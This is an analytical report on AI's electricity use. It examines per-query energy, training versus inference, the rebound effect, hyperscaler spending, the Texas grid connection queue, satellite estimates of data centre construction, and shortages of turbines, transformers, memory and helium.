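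### Ten billion queries a day

Spencer and colleagues set these small numbers against the size of the industry. They assume 10 billion queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, and allow a generous 1 Wh for each:

10 billion × 1 Wh × 365 days ≈ 3.6 TWh a year

This total is under 1% of the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025. It equals an average demand of about 0.4 GW, while leading AI companies are each trying to secure tens of gigawatts. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, Ritchie compares the total with 155 TWh, the most that AI-focused data centres could have used in 2025 according to the IEA's figures, and gets about 2%.

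The IEA said in June 2026, in slides on the study by Spencer and colleagues, that data centres' electricity could generate more text than all the world's adults could read. This is about right. At 0.31 Wh for a 300-token answer, 485 TWh would give each of roughly 6 billion adults 700 answers a day, which would take some 11 hours to read.

The arithmetic does not show what the planned capacity is for. None of the companies that published energy figures per query has broken down its capacity by use, so possible uses can only be judged on plausibility.

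Agents are the IEA's main explanation for future growth, but they can't explain much of the consumption in 2025. At 50 Wh each, it would have taken more than 8 billion agentic tasks a day to use 155 TWh, more than one for every person on Earth. It would have taken around 140 million people using agents as heavily as Hausfather, at 3 kWh a day. Agents could account for more in the future because they can run without anyone waiting for an answer, so human attention doesn't limit their number. But in its slides, the IEA infers the growth of agents partly from how much companies are investing, and that inference fails if the companies are building too much.

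Image generation probably adds little to total electricity use. The image generators in AI Energy Score's tests, mostly older models, used between 0.19 and 1.64 Wh of GPU electricity per image. Even at the highest figure, a billion images a day would need only 0.6 TWh a year. Video could add much more, since the IEA estimates that a video can take hundreds to thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. At 300 Wh each, 100 million videos a day would use 11 TWh a year. Ritchie found no good data on the number of videos or the energy they need.

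She thinks the most plausible explanation is the spread of AI through other services, such as summaries in search results, social media feeds, advertising, translation and business software. People use these without typing a prompt, so they don't appear in the companies' query counts. I wouldn't call this the best guess available, because it has no measurements behind it and rests mainly on the other candidates looking too small.

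### Training against inference

Training is the other large candidate, but the IEA is more confident about its share of energy use than its evidence justifies. Spencer and colleagues state, without a figure or source, that the balance of AI energy use has "already shifted decisively from training to inference". A few pages later, they list large-scale training among the uses that might account for the planned capacity.

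The available numbers don't settle the matter. According to Ritchie, the final training run for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, reportedly used 0.31 TWh. ChatGPT, the world's most popular chatbot, would use about the same amount answering prompts for a year, based on 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025 and OpenAI's figure of 0.34 Wh per prompt.

Final training runs made up less than a quarter of the computing for research and development at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Ostrovsky. The rest went to experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models. If xAI's proportions were similar, developing Grok 4 took at least 1.2 TWh. Ten projects on that scale would need at least 12 TWh, which is several times the IEA's figure for 10 billion queries but less than a tenth of 155 TWh.

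The IEA's statement is plausible if search, advertising and business services run AI models on a huge scale, but these uses are the part of inference with the least data. The line between training and inference is also blurred. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model produces large numbers of trial answers and learns from their scores. Producing those answers is the same kind of computing as inference.

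Oviedo and colleagues see training loads, rapid adoption and concentrated construction as a greater strain on power grids than inference. This doesn't contradict the IEA, because training can be harder on a grid even if it uses less energy over the year. Operators can spread inference over many sites, while a large training run concentrates demand at one or a few.

### The Jevons paradox

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper power encouraged people to find more uses for it. Economists call this kind of increase a rebound. The Jevons paradox occurs when the rebound is larger than the original saving. If the energy per task halves, total consumption rises only if the number of tasks more than doubles.

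Spencer and colleagues apply the idea to AI, arguing that efficiency makes AI cheaper and more capable, so people use it more. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* attributes AI's energy demand to three uncertain trends: efficiency, uptake and the changing capabilities of models. In simple terms, total energy is the number of users times the tasks per user times the average energy per task.

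ChatGPT, the largest service, had about a billion weekly users by June 2026, according to Ostrovsky, 20 times the 50 million of 2023. Google measured a 33-fold fall in energy per task in a single year. If ChatGPT had matched that fall and the number of prompts per user had stayed the same, it would have used less electricity to answer prompts. The growth in users alone therefore doesn't establish a Jevons paradox, at least for simple chat.

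Nobody outside the companies can track how many tasks each user runs or what kinds of tasks they are, and the mix of tasks can easily outweigh the other factors. If every query uses 0.31 Wh and then one in a hundred becomes an agentic task at 50 Wh, the average rises to 0.81 Wh, more than two and a half times as much. Oviedo and colleagues similarly find that making 10% of queries long reasoning tasks can more than double total consumption. A chart in the IEA's slides shows use of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, rising steeply between April 2025 and April 2026. This is evidence of growth, but the chart covers only one service and measures activity rather than electricity use.

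Even complete data on use wouldn't show why it has grown. Hausfather argues that if 150-fold better chips were going to reduce AI's energy use, they would have done so by now. This shows that efficiency hasn't been enough to offset growth, but not that it caused the growth, which could also have come from better models, heavy investment or free access. A proper test of the paradox would need to measure how much use rises when the cost of a task falls and nothing else changes.

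The size of the rebound also depends on the type of saving. Electricity costs little compared with AI hardware, so a lower PUE barely changes the price of an answer and should cause little rebound. Batching and smaller models also cut the time each answer needs on an expensive accelerator, which makes AI much cheaper to provide and gives companies more reason to expand its use.

Despite the paradox, efficiency can hold electricity consumption down for years when it improves faster than computing work grows. Oviedo and colleagues cite a 1999 forecast that the internet could use half of US electricity by 2010, when data centres' actual share peaked at around 2%. A 2015 projection put data centres' worldwide consumption in 2030 at 8,000 TWh, more than eight times what the IEA now expects.

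Companies are now short of computing capacity. An operator that halves the energy per answer can use the same accelerators to produce twice as many answers, and its electricity use hardly changes. As long as every chip has work waiting, total electricity use depends largely on how many chips have a power supply. Efficiency would reduce consumption only if operators ran out of work for their chips or bought fewer of them.

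## Spending plans, connection queues and sites under construction

The number of chips that can be powered over the next few years depends largely on what companies are paying for and building now. Company accounts, connection queues and satellite images suggest very different amounts of growth. The five largest spenders' planned investment for 2026 would pay for perhaps 14 to 18 GW of new AI data centres. In Texas alone, developers had asked for more than 400 GW of connections by August. Builders had finished a little over 6 GW at 21 of the largest AI sites in the United States by early 2026.

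### What the largest companies are spending

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025. In April 2026 Spencer and colleagues put the five companies' plans for 2026 at $715 billion, 75% more. That is well above the nearly $600 billion that the entire US energy sector invested in 2024 and, according to the IEA, more than the world invests in producing oil and gas. The spending total excludes CoreWeave and Nebius, which the study elsewhere groups with Oracle as neo-clouds.

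The plans have grown since April. Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together, these four could spend $740 billion, more than the IEA's April figure for all five.

An advanced AI data centre, including its computing equipment, costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. Spencer and colleagues put this at five to ten times the cost of a nuclear power plant of the same capacity. One gigawatt therefore costs $40 billion to $50 billion, and $715 billion would pay for 14 to 18 GW.

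Planned spending is only a rough guide to how much capacity the companies will add. Some of the money goes on other things, such as Amazon's warehouses, and some replaces old servers. Part of the increase in spending also reflects more expensive servers, because memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026.

Even so, the plans are large compared with the IEA's projection. Its Base Case requires $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres worldwide from 2026 to 2030, an average of $780 billion a year. The five companies alone would provide most of that if they kept spending $715 billion a year. The $3.9 trillion estimate comes from the IEA's 2025 study and is in 2024 dollars, so it does not reflect the later jump in memory prices. Unless costs have risen a great deal, the companies' plans point to faster growth than the Base Case. Spencer and colleagues left the projection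 almost unchanged because they expect physical shortages to hold construction back.

### The turn to debt

Until recently the hyperscalers paid for most of their data centres with cash from their existing businesses. Spencer and colleagues expected capital spending to absorb almost all of that cash in 2026. By October that spending had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more than their businesses brought in, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026).

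Normally cash-rich companies in the sector issued around $200 billion of debt in 2025. Borrowing instead of spending their own cash makes their plans more sensitive to interest rates and to investors' confidence that AI will earn enough to repay the debt.

Investors had become more cautious by early 2026. The market value of the hyperscalers rose by about $2 trillion between March and October 2025, and that of four leading chip designers, including NVIDIA, rose by $2.5 trillion. Both then stagnated until February 2026. The three neo-clouds more than doubled in value and then lost almost all of the gain. Only chip manufacturers continued to rise strongly in value, helped by the memory shortage.

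Spending plans are good evidence for about a year ahead, because companies have to order servers and start buildings well before they use them. They are weaker evidence for 2028 or 2030, which depend on orders that nobody has placed yet. They are also little help in working out location, since a company's total usually covers sites in many countries.

### Which energy shares move with AI shares

The share prices of most energy companies offer only weak evidence that investors expect data centres to transform the energy business. Between December 2022 and January 2026, the value of US electric utilities rose by about 38% in the main data centre areas and by 17% elsewhere, while the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose by more than 70%.

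Spencer and colleagues also tested whether energy shares had started to move with AI shares from day to day. They compared January 2018 to November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with December 2022 to January 2026. They estimated how strongly the shares of each of ten groups of energy companies responded to changes in AI shares, and whether that response had changed between the two periods. For example, if a group's shares used to gain 0.2% when AI shares gained 1% and now gain 0.7%, the response has strengthened by half a percentage point. The calculation allows for some general market conditions and for changes in US policy, such as the Inflation Reduction Act's support for clean energy.

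Most groups, including US utilities, showed no statistically significant change. The link strengthened most for US nuclear companies and for makers of large gas turbines and grid equipment. This fits the pattern of shortages, since manufacturers with full order books can raise prices, while regulators limit what most utilities can earn.

The test measures investors' beliefs, which can be wrong. Someone who wants to bet on AI may buy shares in a turbine maker as well as in NVIDIA, which would strengthen the link between their share prices even if data centres ordered few turbines. Turbine and transformer makers also benefit from electrification in general. Even if investors are mistaken, a sharp fall in AI shares would probably lower these manufacturers' shares too, and they would find it harder to raise money for new factories.

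### The Texas connection queue

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, publishes unusually detailed figures on connection requests from large customers. The requests totalled about 63 GW in December 2024 and 130 GW in April 2025. Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* gives a total of 226 GW in November 2025, about 77% of it from data centres. By January 2026 the total was over 230 GW.

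The queue then nearly doubled in three months. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026), a March presentation, reports 137 new requests totalling about 140 GW. By August the queue had reached 474 GW and more than 1,800 projects, about 90% of them data centres, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026).

Peak demand on the Texas grid stood at a record of about 85 GW when the IEA wrote its study. A heatwave raised the record to an unofficial 87.4 GW on 22 July 2026, according to *Texas likely sets new power demand record during extreme heat* (Barker, 2026). The connection queue is more than five times as large.

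These projects cannot all go ahead. If data centres account for 90% of the 474 GW, their requests total about 427 GW, nearly four times the capacity of all the world's data centres in 2025. At the IEA's cost per kilowatt, building that much capacity would cost $17 trillion to $21 trillion. The IEA expects worldwide investment of $3.9 trillion by 2030.

Many requests are duplicates. A developer that wants one 1 GW data centre can request a connection at three sites, which adds 3 GW to the queue, and build wherever it gets power first. Other requests are speculative. Someone with rights to land may apply in the hope of selling the site to a technology company, because a place in the queue raises the land's value. ERCOT and data centre companies told Texas officials that many projects lack financing or a tenant for the servers, ABC13 Houston reported.

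Applying early for a grid connection can be sensible even for a serious developer, since others may take the available capacity first. But when every developer does this, the queue grows much faster than the number of data centres they intend to build.

### How far the Texas projects have got

The stage each project has reached is more informative than the total. In its monthly report for April, ERCOT (2026) divided the queue as follows:

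| Stage | Capacity (GW) | Share of queue |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Planning requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to energise but not operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |
| Total | 445.8 | 100% |

Almost three-quarters of the capacity either still lacked the information ERCOT needed to begin a review or had been reviewed but not approved. Only 31 GW, including the sites already operating, had moved past the review stage.

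Most of the requests were less than two years old, and many are for the early 2030s, so even a serious project would usually still be waiting. The 1.3% in operation is therefore not a completion rate. Calculating one would mean following requests made in the same year and counting how many were operating by the date their developers had promised.

ERCOT proposed something close to this in May 2026. Its *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) describes a "historical realization rate", the share of computing sites due to start by 1 March 2026 that did so. The notice explains the method but does not give the rate. The rate would apply mainly to projects close to completion and would be far too optimistic for those that had not submitted any studies.

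The consultancy Ascend Analytics assumes in *Texas Hits New Peak Demand Record, but Supply Constraints will Limit Growth* that 55.4% of proposed loads will succeed. Applied to all 427 GW of data centre requests, that share would give 237 GW, more than twice the world's data centre capacity. Ascend's own total for Texas is much lower, at 120 GW, partly because it also allows for delays.

Approved sites also use less than their approved amount. According to ERCOT's March presentation, large customers had approval for 9,042 megawatts, but the sum of each site's highest demand in a month was 3,883 megawatts, or 43% of the approved amount. The slides date this measurement to March 2025, which is probably a misprint for 2026. If the date is right, some of the gap is growth in approvals over the following year. The sites' highest combined demand at any one moment was 3,801 megawatts, almost as much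 as the sum of their separate peaks. Large computing sites evidently tend to have high demand at the same time, so a grid operator can't count on one using little power while another uses a lot.

### Forecasting from the queue

An inflated queue causes trouble because grid operators use it to plan. ERCOT used information from power line companies to produce a preliminary forecast of peak demand of 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032. It released the forecast with the caution that it "is not a prediction of what will be built". ERCOT (2026) acknowledged in its June report that few of the companies and officials involved found the higher figure credible.

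Cobler (2026), in *ERCOT*, reported a less extreme projection in July, with demand doubling by 2032 to a peak of roughly 175 GW, less than half of the preliminary forecast. Even this would be a very large change for a grid that took decades to reach its present size. Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues from ERCOT and the consultancy DNV, who prepared a ten-year forecast of data centre demand in Texas, write that utilities and grid managers have found it very hard to produce forecasts they can defend.

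In June 2026 Texas's utility regulator, the Public Utility Commission, told ERCOT to base its forecast on projects that pass a stricter test of readiness. ERCOT expected requests totalling a little over 100 GW to qualify for a joint study. By August, 250 to 300 projects totalling 200 GW were in line for the study, so either developers had hurried to meet the conditions or the first estimate was too low.

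Contracts are a better sign of commitment, but they may still overstate growth. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that AEP Texas, one of the state's power line companies, has contracts for 41 GW of new demand by 2030. Data centres and cryptocurrency miners account for 88% of this, or 36 GW. If all 36 GW were for advanced AI data centres, it would cost $1.4 trillion to $1.8 trillion, more than a third of what the IEA expects the world to invest in data centres over five years. It seems unlikely that so much of the world's investment will go to one company's territory.

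The governor, Greg Abbott, added further delay on 3 August by stopping new data centre connections until ERCOT had checked the projects' owners, tax breaks, water use and electricity needs. Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026) gives 10 December as the target for the audit report. The 17 projects closest to connecting have a combined peak demand of only 6.6 GW, which they would reach over about five years. Rains (2026), in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, reported in November that state regulators had resumed reviewing data centres' environmental permits. These permits are separate from approval to connect to the grid.

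### Alberta and the lists of planned projects

In response to a government campaign to attract data centres, developers in Alberta, Canada, requested 16 GW of grid connections, more than the province's peak demand. The grid operator set a temporary limit of 1.2 GW, or 7.5% of the requested capacity, to protect reliability. In the short term, the limit is a better guide than the queue to how much data centres can add to Alberta's demand.

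Research firms keep lists of planned data centres and try to exclude weak projects. In early 2026 Omdia's worldwide list of hyperscale and colocation projects contained enough capacity to at least double what was already installed, about 80 GW. Data centres had requested 160 GW of connections in Texas alone. The lists are probably closer than connection requests to what companies will build, but they depend on the researchers' judgement of which announcements are credible.

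Lists of planned data centres are least reliable where a few enormous projects make up most of the total. Planned data centres in the Middle East come to almost 10 GW, and the very large ones alone have about ten times the region's current capacity. Delaying or cancelling one of them could greatly change a country's forecast. The European Union's planned capacity is 2.3 times its installed capacity.

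Some announced projects fail. Local opposition blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to Data Center Watch figures that Spencer and colleagues cite. Developers have cancelled many projects in China, where senior officials have warned against overinvestment. Neither example gives a failure rate, because delayed projects may still open.

### Measuring construction from satellite images

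Satellite images avoid much of this uncertainty because they show actual construction, whereas developers can submit duplicate applications for the same project. Spencer and colleagues used them to follow 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, with planned capacities from 600 MW to 5 GW. The sites' estimated completed capacity tripled in 18 months to more than 6 GW, an increase of about 4 GW.

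The images don't show power capacity, so the researchers estimated it in proportion to completed floor space. For example, if a 1 GW site will have 200,000 square metres of data halls when finished and images show 80,000 square metres complete, the estimate is 400 MW.

This works well if every hall has about the same power density. But newer AI servers need far more power in the same space, so the first halls on a site may have less capacity than later ones, and the estimate would then be too high. A finished hall may also stand empty while its owner waits for chips or a grid connection. The 6 GW therefore better indicates how much power the buildings could use than how much they use now. If they ran at an average of 75% of that capacity, they would use about 39 TWh a year, nearly as much as the increase in US data centre electricity use in 2025.

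Epoch AI, a research group that also tracks large AI data centres by satellite, relies more on the cooling equipment on roofs and beside buildings. Each cooling unit can remove only so much heat, so the number and size of the units limit how much power the site can use. Builders usually install this equipment after the roof is on, so Epoch AI's method should detect new capacity later than measuring floor space does, but give a better idea of how much is ready to use. Its estimates can also be wrong if a site has spare cooling units or a design that is hard to identify from above.

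The 21 sites added less than 3 GW of capacity a year, far below the 14 to 18 GW a year that the largest companies' spending could pay for. The gap is less surprising given that the companies also build elsewhere, put new chips in older buildings and spend money on sites long before the halls are finished. The satellite study covers only some very large US projects, and the threefold increase it found started from only about 2 GW.

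Because all 21 sites were under construction, the study can't show what share of announced projects get that far. A company that starts construction also may not build the whole site. Some of the largest data centres under construction have planned investment of $20 billion to $50 billion, which would pay for 0.4 to 1.25 GW at the IEA's cost per kilowatt. A 5 GW site would cost $200 billion or more, so the published budgets for the biggest projects probably cover only the first phases or leave out the servers.

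Satellite images are most useful for forecasting electricity use over the next year or two, because the data centres that will use it are already built or under construction. They are little help in forecasting for 2030, since construction has not started on many of the data centres due to open by then.

### Why data centres cluster

AI training does not need to be close to the people who use the model, so developers could build in remote places with plenty of power, but 19 of the 21 sites are within 65 km of the centre of a city with at least 100,000 people. Spencer and colleagues take this as evidence that AI data centres still tend to be near urban areas, although their location is more flexible than that of traditional ones. This is weak evidence because 65 km is a long way and a city of 100,000 people is not large. Comparing the sites with conventional data centres, or with other places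 that have similar power lines, would show more clearly how much being near a city affects where developers build.

Even the smallest of the 21 sites, at 600 megawatts, could use about four times as much electricity as a typical US city of 100,000 people. The United States uses somewhat more than 4,000 TWh a year for about 340 million people, an average of roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, or about 140 megawatts for a city of that size.

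Spencer and colleagues defined a cluster as a group of data centres with at least 500 megawatts of combined designed capacity within a radius of 100 km. They identified the clusters with DBSCAN, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points. It links sites in chains, so a cluster can extend beyond 100 km as long as each site has neighbours within range.

About 60% of the world's data centre capacity is in clusters. That share would rise to over 65% once the sites under construction open, and to over 70% if developers built everything they have announced. About 65% of the data centres under construction are in existing clusters, compared with nearly 55% of those that developers have only announced.

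The trend depends partly on how a cluster is defined. A single AI site can now exceed 500 megawatts, so one isolated campus may count as a new cluster. Part of the projected increase may therefore reflect larger data centres rather than a stronger tendency to build close together.

Data centres tend to cluster because they need fibre-optic cables, strong power lines, skilled workers and often customers nearby, and each new site makes it more worthwhile for others to provide these. Tax incentives, which at least 37 US states offered in late 2025, add to the effect. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, nearly all planned projects are inside or next to the existing cluster. In Texas, by contrast, most planned capacity is in new clusters near Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Austin, and some is close to energy supplies far from any large city. Europe's planned projects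 are more spread out than those in the United States or Asia.

Data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity but as much as 20% to 30% in some states and metropolitan areas, because they are clustered. If the clusters' share of data centre electricity use matches their 60% share of capacity, they used about 290 TWh in 2025. If that were a quarter of all electricity use in the areas around them, those areas would use about 1,160 TWh, or 4% of the world total.

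The local percentage also depends on the area measured. A data centre that uses a quarter of a county's electricity may use only 2% of the state's. The county figure is more useful for planning a new substation, while the state or regional figure is more useful for deciding how many power plants to build, because power lines can bring electricity in from elsewhere.

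## Shortages of grid connections, turbines, transformers and memory chips

Bringing in electricity from elsewhere requires power lines, transformers and power plants with spare capacity. All of these were scarce in 2025 and 2026, as were the memory chips that AI servers need. A developer can build a data centre in one to two years, according to the IEA, but getting most of these things takes longer.

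| What a data centre depends on | Wait for a new order or request |
|---|---|
| Grid connection | As long as five to ten years in many places |
| New transmission line | Four to eight years in advanced economies |
| Gas turbine | About five years |
| Transformer | Two to three years |
| High-bandwidth memory | Shortage until at least late 2027 |

The figure for transmission lines comes from the IEA's 2025 study, *Energy and AI*, and the others come from its April 2026 study. All of them are for new orders and applications. A five-year wait for turbines ordered in 2026 limits the power plants that can open in 2031 but has almost no effect on those opening in 2026.

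### Grid connections and transmission lines

A wait of five to ten years for a grid connection is at the long end of the range. Part of the wait is administrative, since grid operators have to study new power plants as well as new customers. In Texas, where data centres dominate the queue of customers, a separate queue for power plants included 225 GW of wind and solar projects and 57 GW of gas projects in early 2026. The gas projects had doubled since April 2025. The result of each study depends on which other projects go ahead, so when one withdraws, the operator may have to redo the studies for those behind it.

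The rest of the wait is for construction. Building a new line or substation requires finding a route, getting permits, dealing with landowners and ordering equipment. That equipment includes transformers, so the transformer shortage makes the wait for a grid connection longer.

Reforms can shorten the administrative part of the wait for a connection fairly quickly. Many grid operators and regulators are asking developers for larger upfront payments and setting tighter deadlines. Some connect projects by readiness instead of application date, or give priority to sites where the grid has room. Others offer "non-firm" connections, which customers can get sooner if they accept cuts to their supply when the network is full. If half the projects ahead of a serious developer are speculative, removing them could save it years. This would not help where the lines are already full, and the IEA expects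 progress to take time.

The long wait also helps explain why the queues are inflated. When a grid connection takes five years or more and a data centre takes at most two years to build, a developer has to apply long before it knows what it will build or who will rent it.

### Transformers

Large data centres, new power plants and new transmission lines all need transformers. Manufacturers build the largest ones to order, because substations differ in voltage and layout, and workers still do much of the winding by hand. The cores need grain-oriented steel, whose aligned crystals limit the energy lost as the magnetic field changes direction. The IEA lists this steel among the bottlenecks, along with a severe shortage of engineers and skilled workers. A new factory is therefore of limited use until its owner can find steel and train staff.

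Data centres compete for this equipment with much larger customers. In October 2025 Utility Dive reported that hyperscale data centres had ordered $900 million of equipment since January from GE Vernova, one of the main suppliers of turbines and grid equipment, compared with $600 million in all of 2024. But GE Vernova's total orders were $14.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 alone. The comparison understates the influence of data centres, because their figures exclude equipment, such as transformers, that utilities buy to serve them.

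Some manufacturers have responded by buying their suppliers. In October, Martucci (2026) reported in *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer* that GE Vernova had agreed to buy Trench Group. Trench makes bushings, the insulated parts that carry a high-voltage conductor through a transformer's metal casing, as well as coils and the small transformers that grid operators use for measurement. It has 11 factory sites, more than 3,000 employees and over 800 utility and hyperscaler customers, according to MarineLink's *Trench Group to Be Acquired by GE Vernova* (2026).

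Buying Trench should give GE Vernova a more secure supply of parts, but it adds no factories. Trench also supplies components to other manufacturers, which will now depend on a competitor for them. Total supply will grow only if GE Vernova invests more in Trench's factories than the previous owner would have.

Solid-state transformers, a new technology that uses power electronics to convert voltage, might eventually ease the transformer shortage. They need 70% less material than traditional transformers, but large versions are not yet commercially available, so they will do little for data centres that open in the next two or three years.

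### Gas turbines

A gas turbine burns gas and uses the hot exhaust to spin a shaft, which drives a generator. Its blades must withstand temperatures above the melting point of their metal, and few foundries can cast them. Manufacturers also remember the boom around 2000, when orders reached their record and then collapsed, and a company that doubles its factories for a five-year boom may be left with idle ones for decades.

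Worldwide turbine orders rose by about 70% in 2025, to the highest level in 25 years. The IEA reports that US buyers ordered roughly 54 GW and that buyers elsewhere made up nearly 60% of the market. These figures imply a world total of about 130 GW. The leading producers can make 50 to 60 GW a year. Customers therefore ordered more than two years' output in one year, partly because they rushed to secure a place as waits grew longer.

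The IEA concludes that data centres were not the main cause of the worldwide increase in turbine orders. Only about 10% of the US orders, or 5 GW, were clearly for plants that would supply data centres directly. Another 24 GW were for states with large or fast-growing data centre demand, but some of those turbines would have been needed anyway, and orders also rose sharply in states with few data centres. Even if all 29 GW were due to data centres, they would make up less than a quarter of world orders.

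The conclusion is less certain for the growth in orders than for the total. Buyers outside the United States increased their orders by a third, from about 58 GW to 77 GW. If the world total rose by 70%, US orders must have risen from about 20 GW to 54 GW, nearly two-thirds of the global increase. The 29 GW equals about half of the global increase. This is an upper limit, since the same states also ordered some turbines in 2024, but data centres could still have been the largest single cause of the growth.

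GE Vernova's order book shows how demand has changed since then. The figures include slot reservations, which customers pay for to hold a place in the production schedule before they place a firm order.

| End of quarter | Orders and reservations (GW) |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 55 |
| September 2025 | 62 |
| December 2025 | 83 |
| March 2026 | 100 |
| June 2026 | 116 |

In October 2025 GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, expected the company's gas turbine backlog to approach 70 GW by December, but according to the company it reached 83 GW. By July 2026 the backlog was 116 GW and the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). If that backlog fills its factories until the end of 2030, the company would deliver an average of about 26 GW a year, around half of what all the leading producers combined can make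 now.

Strazik told investors on 28 October 2026 that both turbine orders and reservations had slowed, Martucci reported. Demand may be weakening, or buyers may be unwilling to pay for a turbine that arrives in 2031. The wait would remain long in either case. Even if world orders fell from 130 GW to 40 GW a year, producers with a capacity of 50 to 60 GW a year would reduce their backlog by only 10 to 20 GW a year.

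More turbine supply is coming. GE Vernova had added hundreds of workers and machines by October 2025. Patel (2026), in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*, reported in September that Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power were also expanding production and that the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia was selling in the United States again. Another supplier with free production slots may help buyers sooner than new factories would. Some data centre developers want turbines for their own power plants, but they face the same wait as utilities.

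### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed right next to an accelerator. The accelerator has to read a model's parameters repeatedly, and ordinary memory would be too slow to keep up. The leading GPU systems had less than 150 gigabytes of HBM in 2023. According to the IEA, they will have more than 1,000 gigabytes by 2027.

Each gigabyte of HBM also takes three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of conventional memory. Wafers are the silicon discs on which manufacturers make chips. If a factory moves 30% of its wafers from conventional memory to HBM, the HBM replaces only a third of the lost gigabytes, so the factory's total output falls by a fifth. Growing demand from AI has therefore made memory scarce for phones and laptops as well.

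Until mid-2025, the main constraint on chip production was advanced packaging, the step that encloses the finished silicon and connects it to power and cooling. Memory then became the bottleneck. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' worth to about three weeks'. The fall in stocks suggests a real shortage, since speculation alone would not easily explain it. Hoarding would have moved chips into buyers' warehouses, but manufacturers could not have refilled their own at any price.

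A new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation, so the IEA, using an estimate by IDC, expected the shortage to last at least until late 2027. The industry has since become more pessimistic. In July 2026 the chief executive of SK Hynix, the world's second-largest memory manufacturer, expected the shortage to be worst in 2027 and to continue until at least 2030 (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*).

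*2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) reported in August that memory manufacturers had already completed much of their negotiations over 2027 supply, so "sold out" may be slightly too strong. SK Hynix said in October that long-term agreements covered more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

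A manufacturer's forecast of a long shortage encourages customers to sign long contracts at high prices, so it calls for some caution. The manufacturer's accounts are better evidence of a shortage. In the third quarter of 2026 SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62.1 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion won, a margin of 80%. Manufacturers can't normally earn a margin close to that unless customers have no alternative supplier.

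Lack of money isn't holding back new factories, either. SK Hynix plans to invest at least 40 trillion won in capacity in 2026, a third more than in 2025 but less than half of one quarter's profit. It also plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, much of it from the gain on another investment. The company may be unable to build faster, or it may be wary of having too many factories when the boom ends. Its shares fell by just over half from their mid-year peak because investors feared that AI spending would slow. If spending does slow, the shortage could end well before 2030 without any new factories.

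### The limit on AI servers

Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that current production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. This limit matters more than the size of the connection queues for growth in electricity use over the next year or two, because a data centre uses very little electricity without servers, and developers can't equip more sites than the world's chip factories can supply. At that rate, equipping the data centres requested in Texas alone, about 427 GW, would take the world's entire supply of new AI servers for about 17 years.

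A shortage of grid connections is local, whereas a shortage of memory limits the world total. A company that can't get power in Virginia can send its servers to Ohio or Malaysia, so the total may hardly change. In any particular place, the scarcest input limits how much capacity can start running. If memory allows 25 GW of servers in a year but only 18 GW of sites have power, 18 GW will start running and the other 7 GW will sit in warehouses or half-finished halls.

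The limit still allows rapid growth. If 25 GW of servers needed another 5 GW for cooling and other overhead, and ran at 48% of capacity, the average for all data centres in 2025, they would use about 126 TWh a year. The actual increase in 2025 was 69 TWh. AI servers probably use more of their capacity than average, which would raise the figure, but some replace old machines, which would lower the net increase.

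The IEA considers the limit broadly in line with its Base Case, in which companies add around 20 GW of accelerated servers a year by 2030. The limit also fits the spending plans reasonably well. The five largest spenders' investment for 2026 would pay for 14 to 18 GW of AI data centres, which leaves some memory for Chinese companies, smaller cloud providers and other buyers.

The 25 GW figure could easily change. It assumes a certain amount of memory per kilowatt of server power, so the limit would rise if server designs needed less memory and fall if they needed more. Manufacturers could also raise the limit by switching more of their existing production lines from memory for phones and laptops to HBM, and current high prices give them good reason to do so.

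### Helium and the Middle East conflict

Chip factories use helium to cool equipment and prevent contamination, because it conducts heat very well and doesn't react with other substances. No substitute works as well for high-performance chips. Before the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium.

Strikes damaged Qatar's plants at Ras Laffan, and the state producer declared force majeure, which released it from its delivery contracts. The partial closure of the Strait of Hormuz also restricted shipping. The IEA cites a cut of around 14% in Qatar's annual helium exports, but also a temporary loss of about a third of world production. The first figure probably reflects lasting damage to the plants, and the second the period when almost no Qatari helium reached customers. If so, the lasting loss is 14% of a third, or about 5% of world supply.

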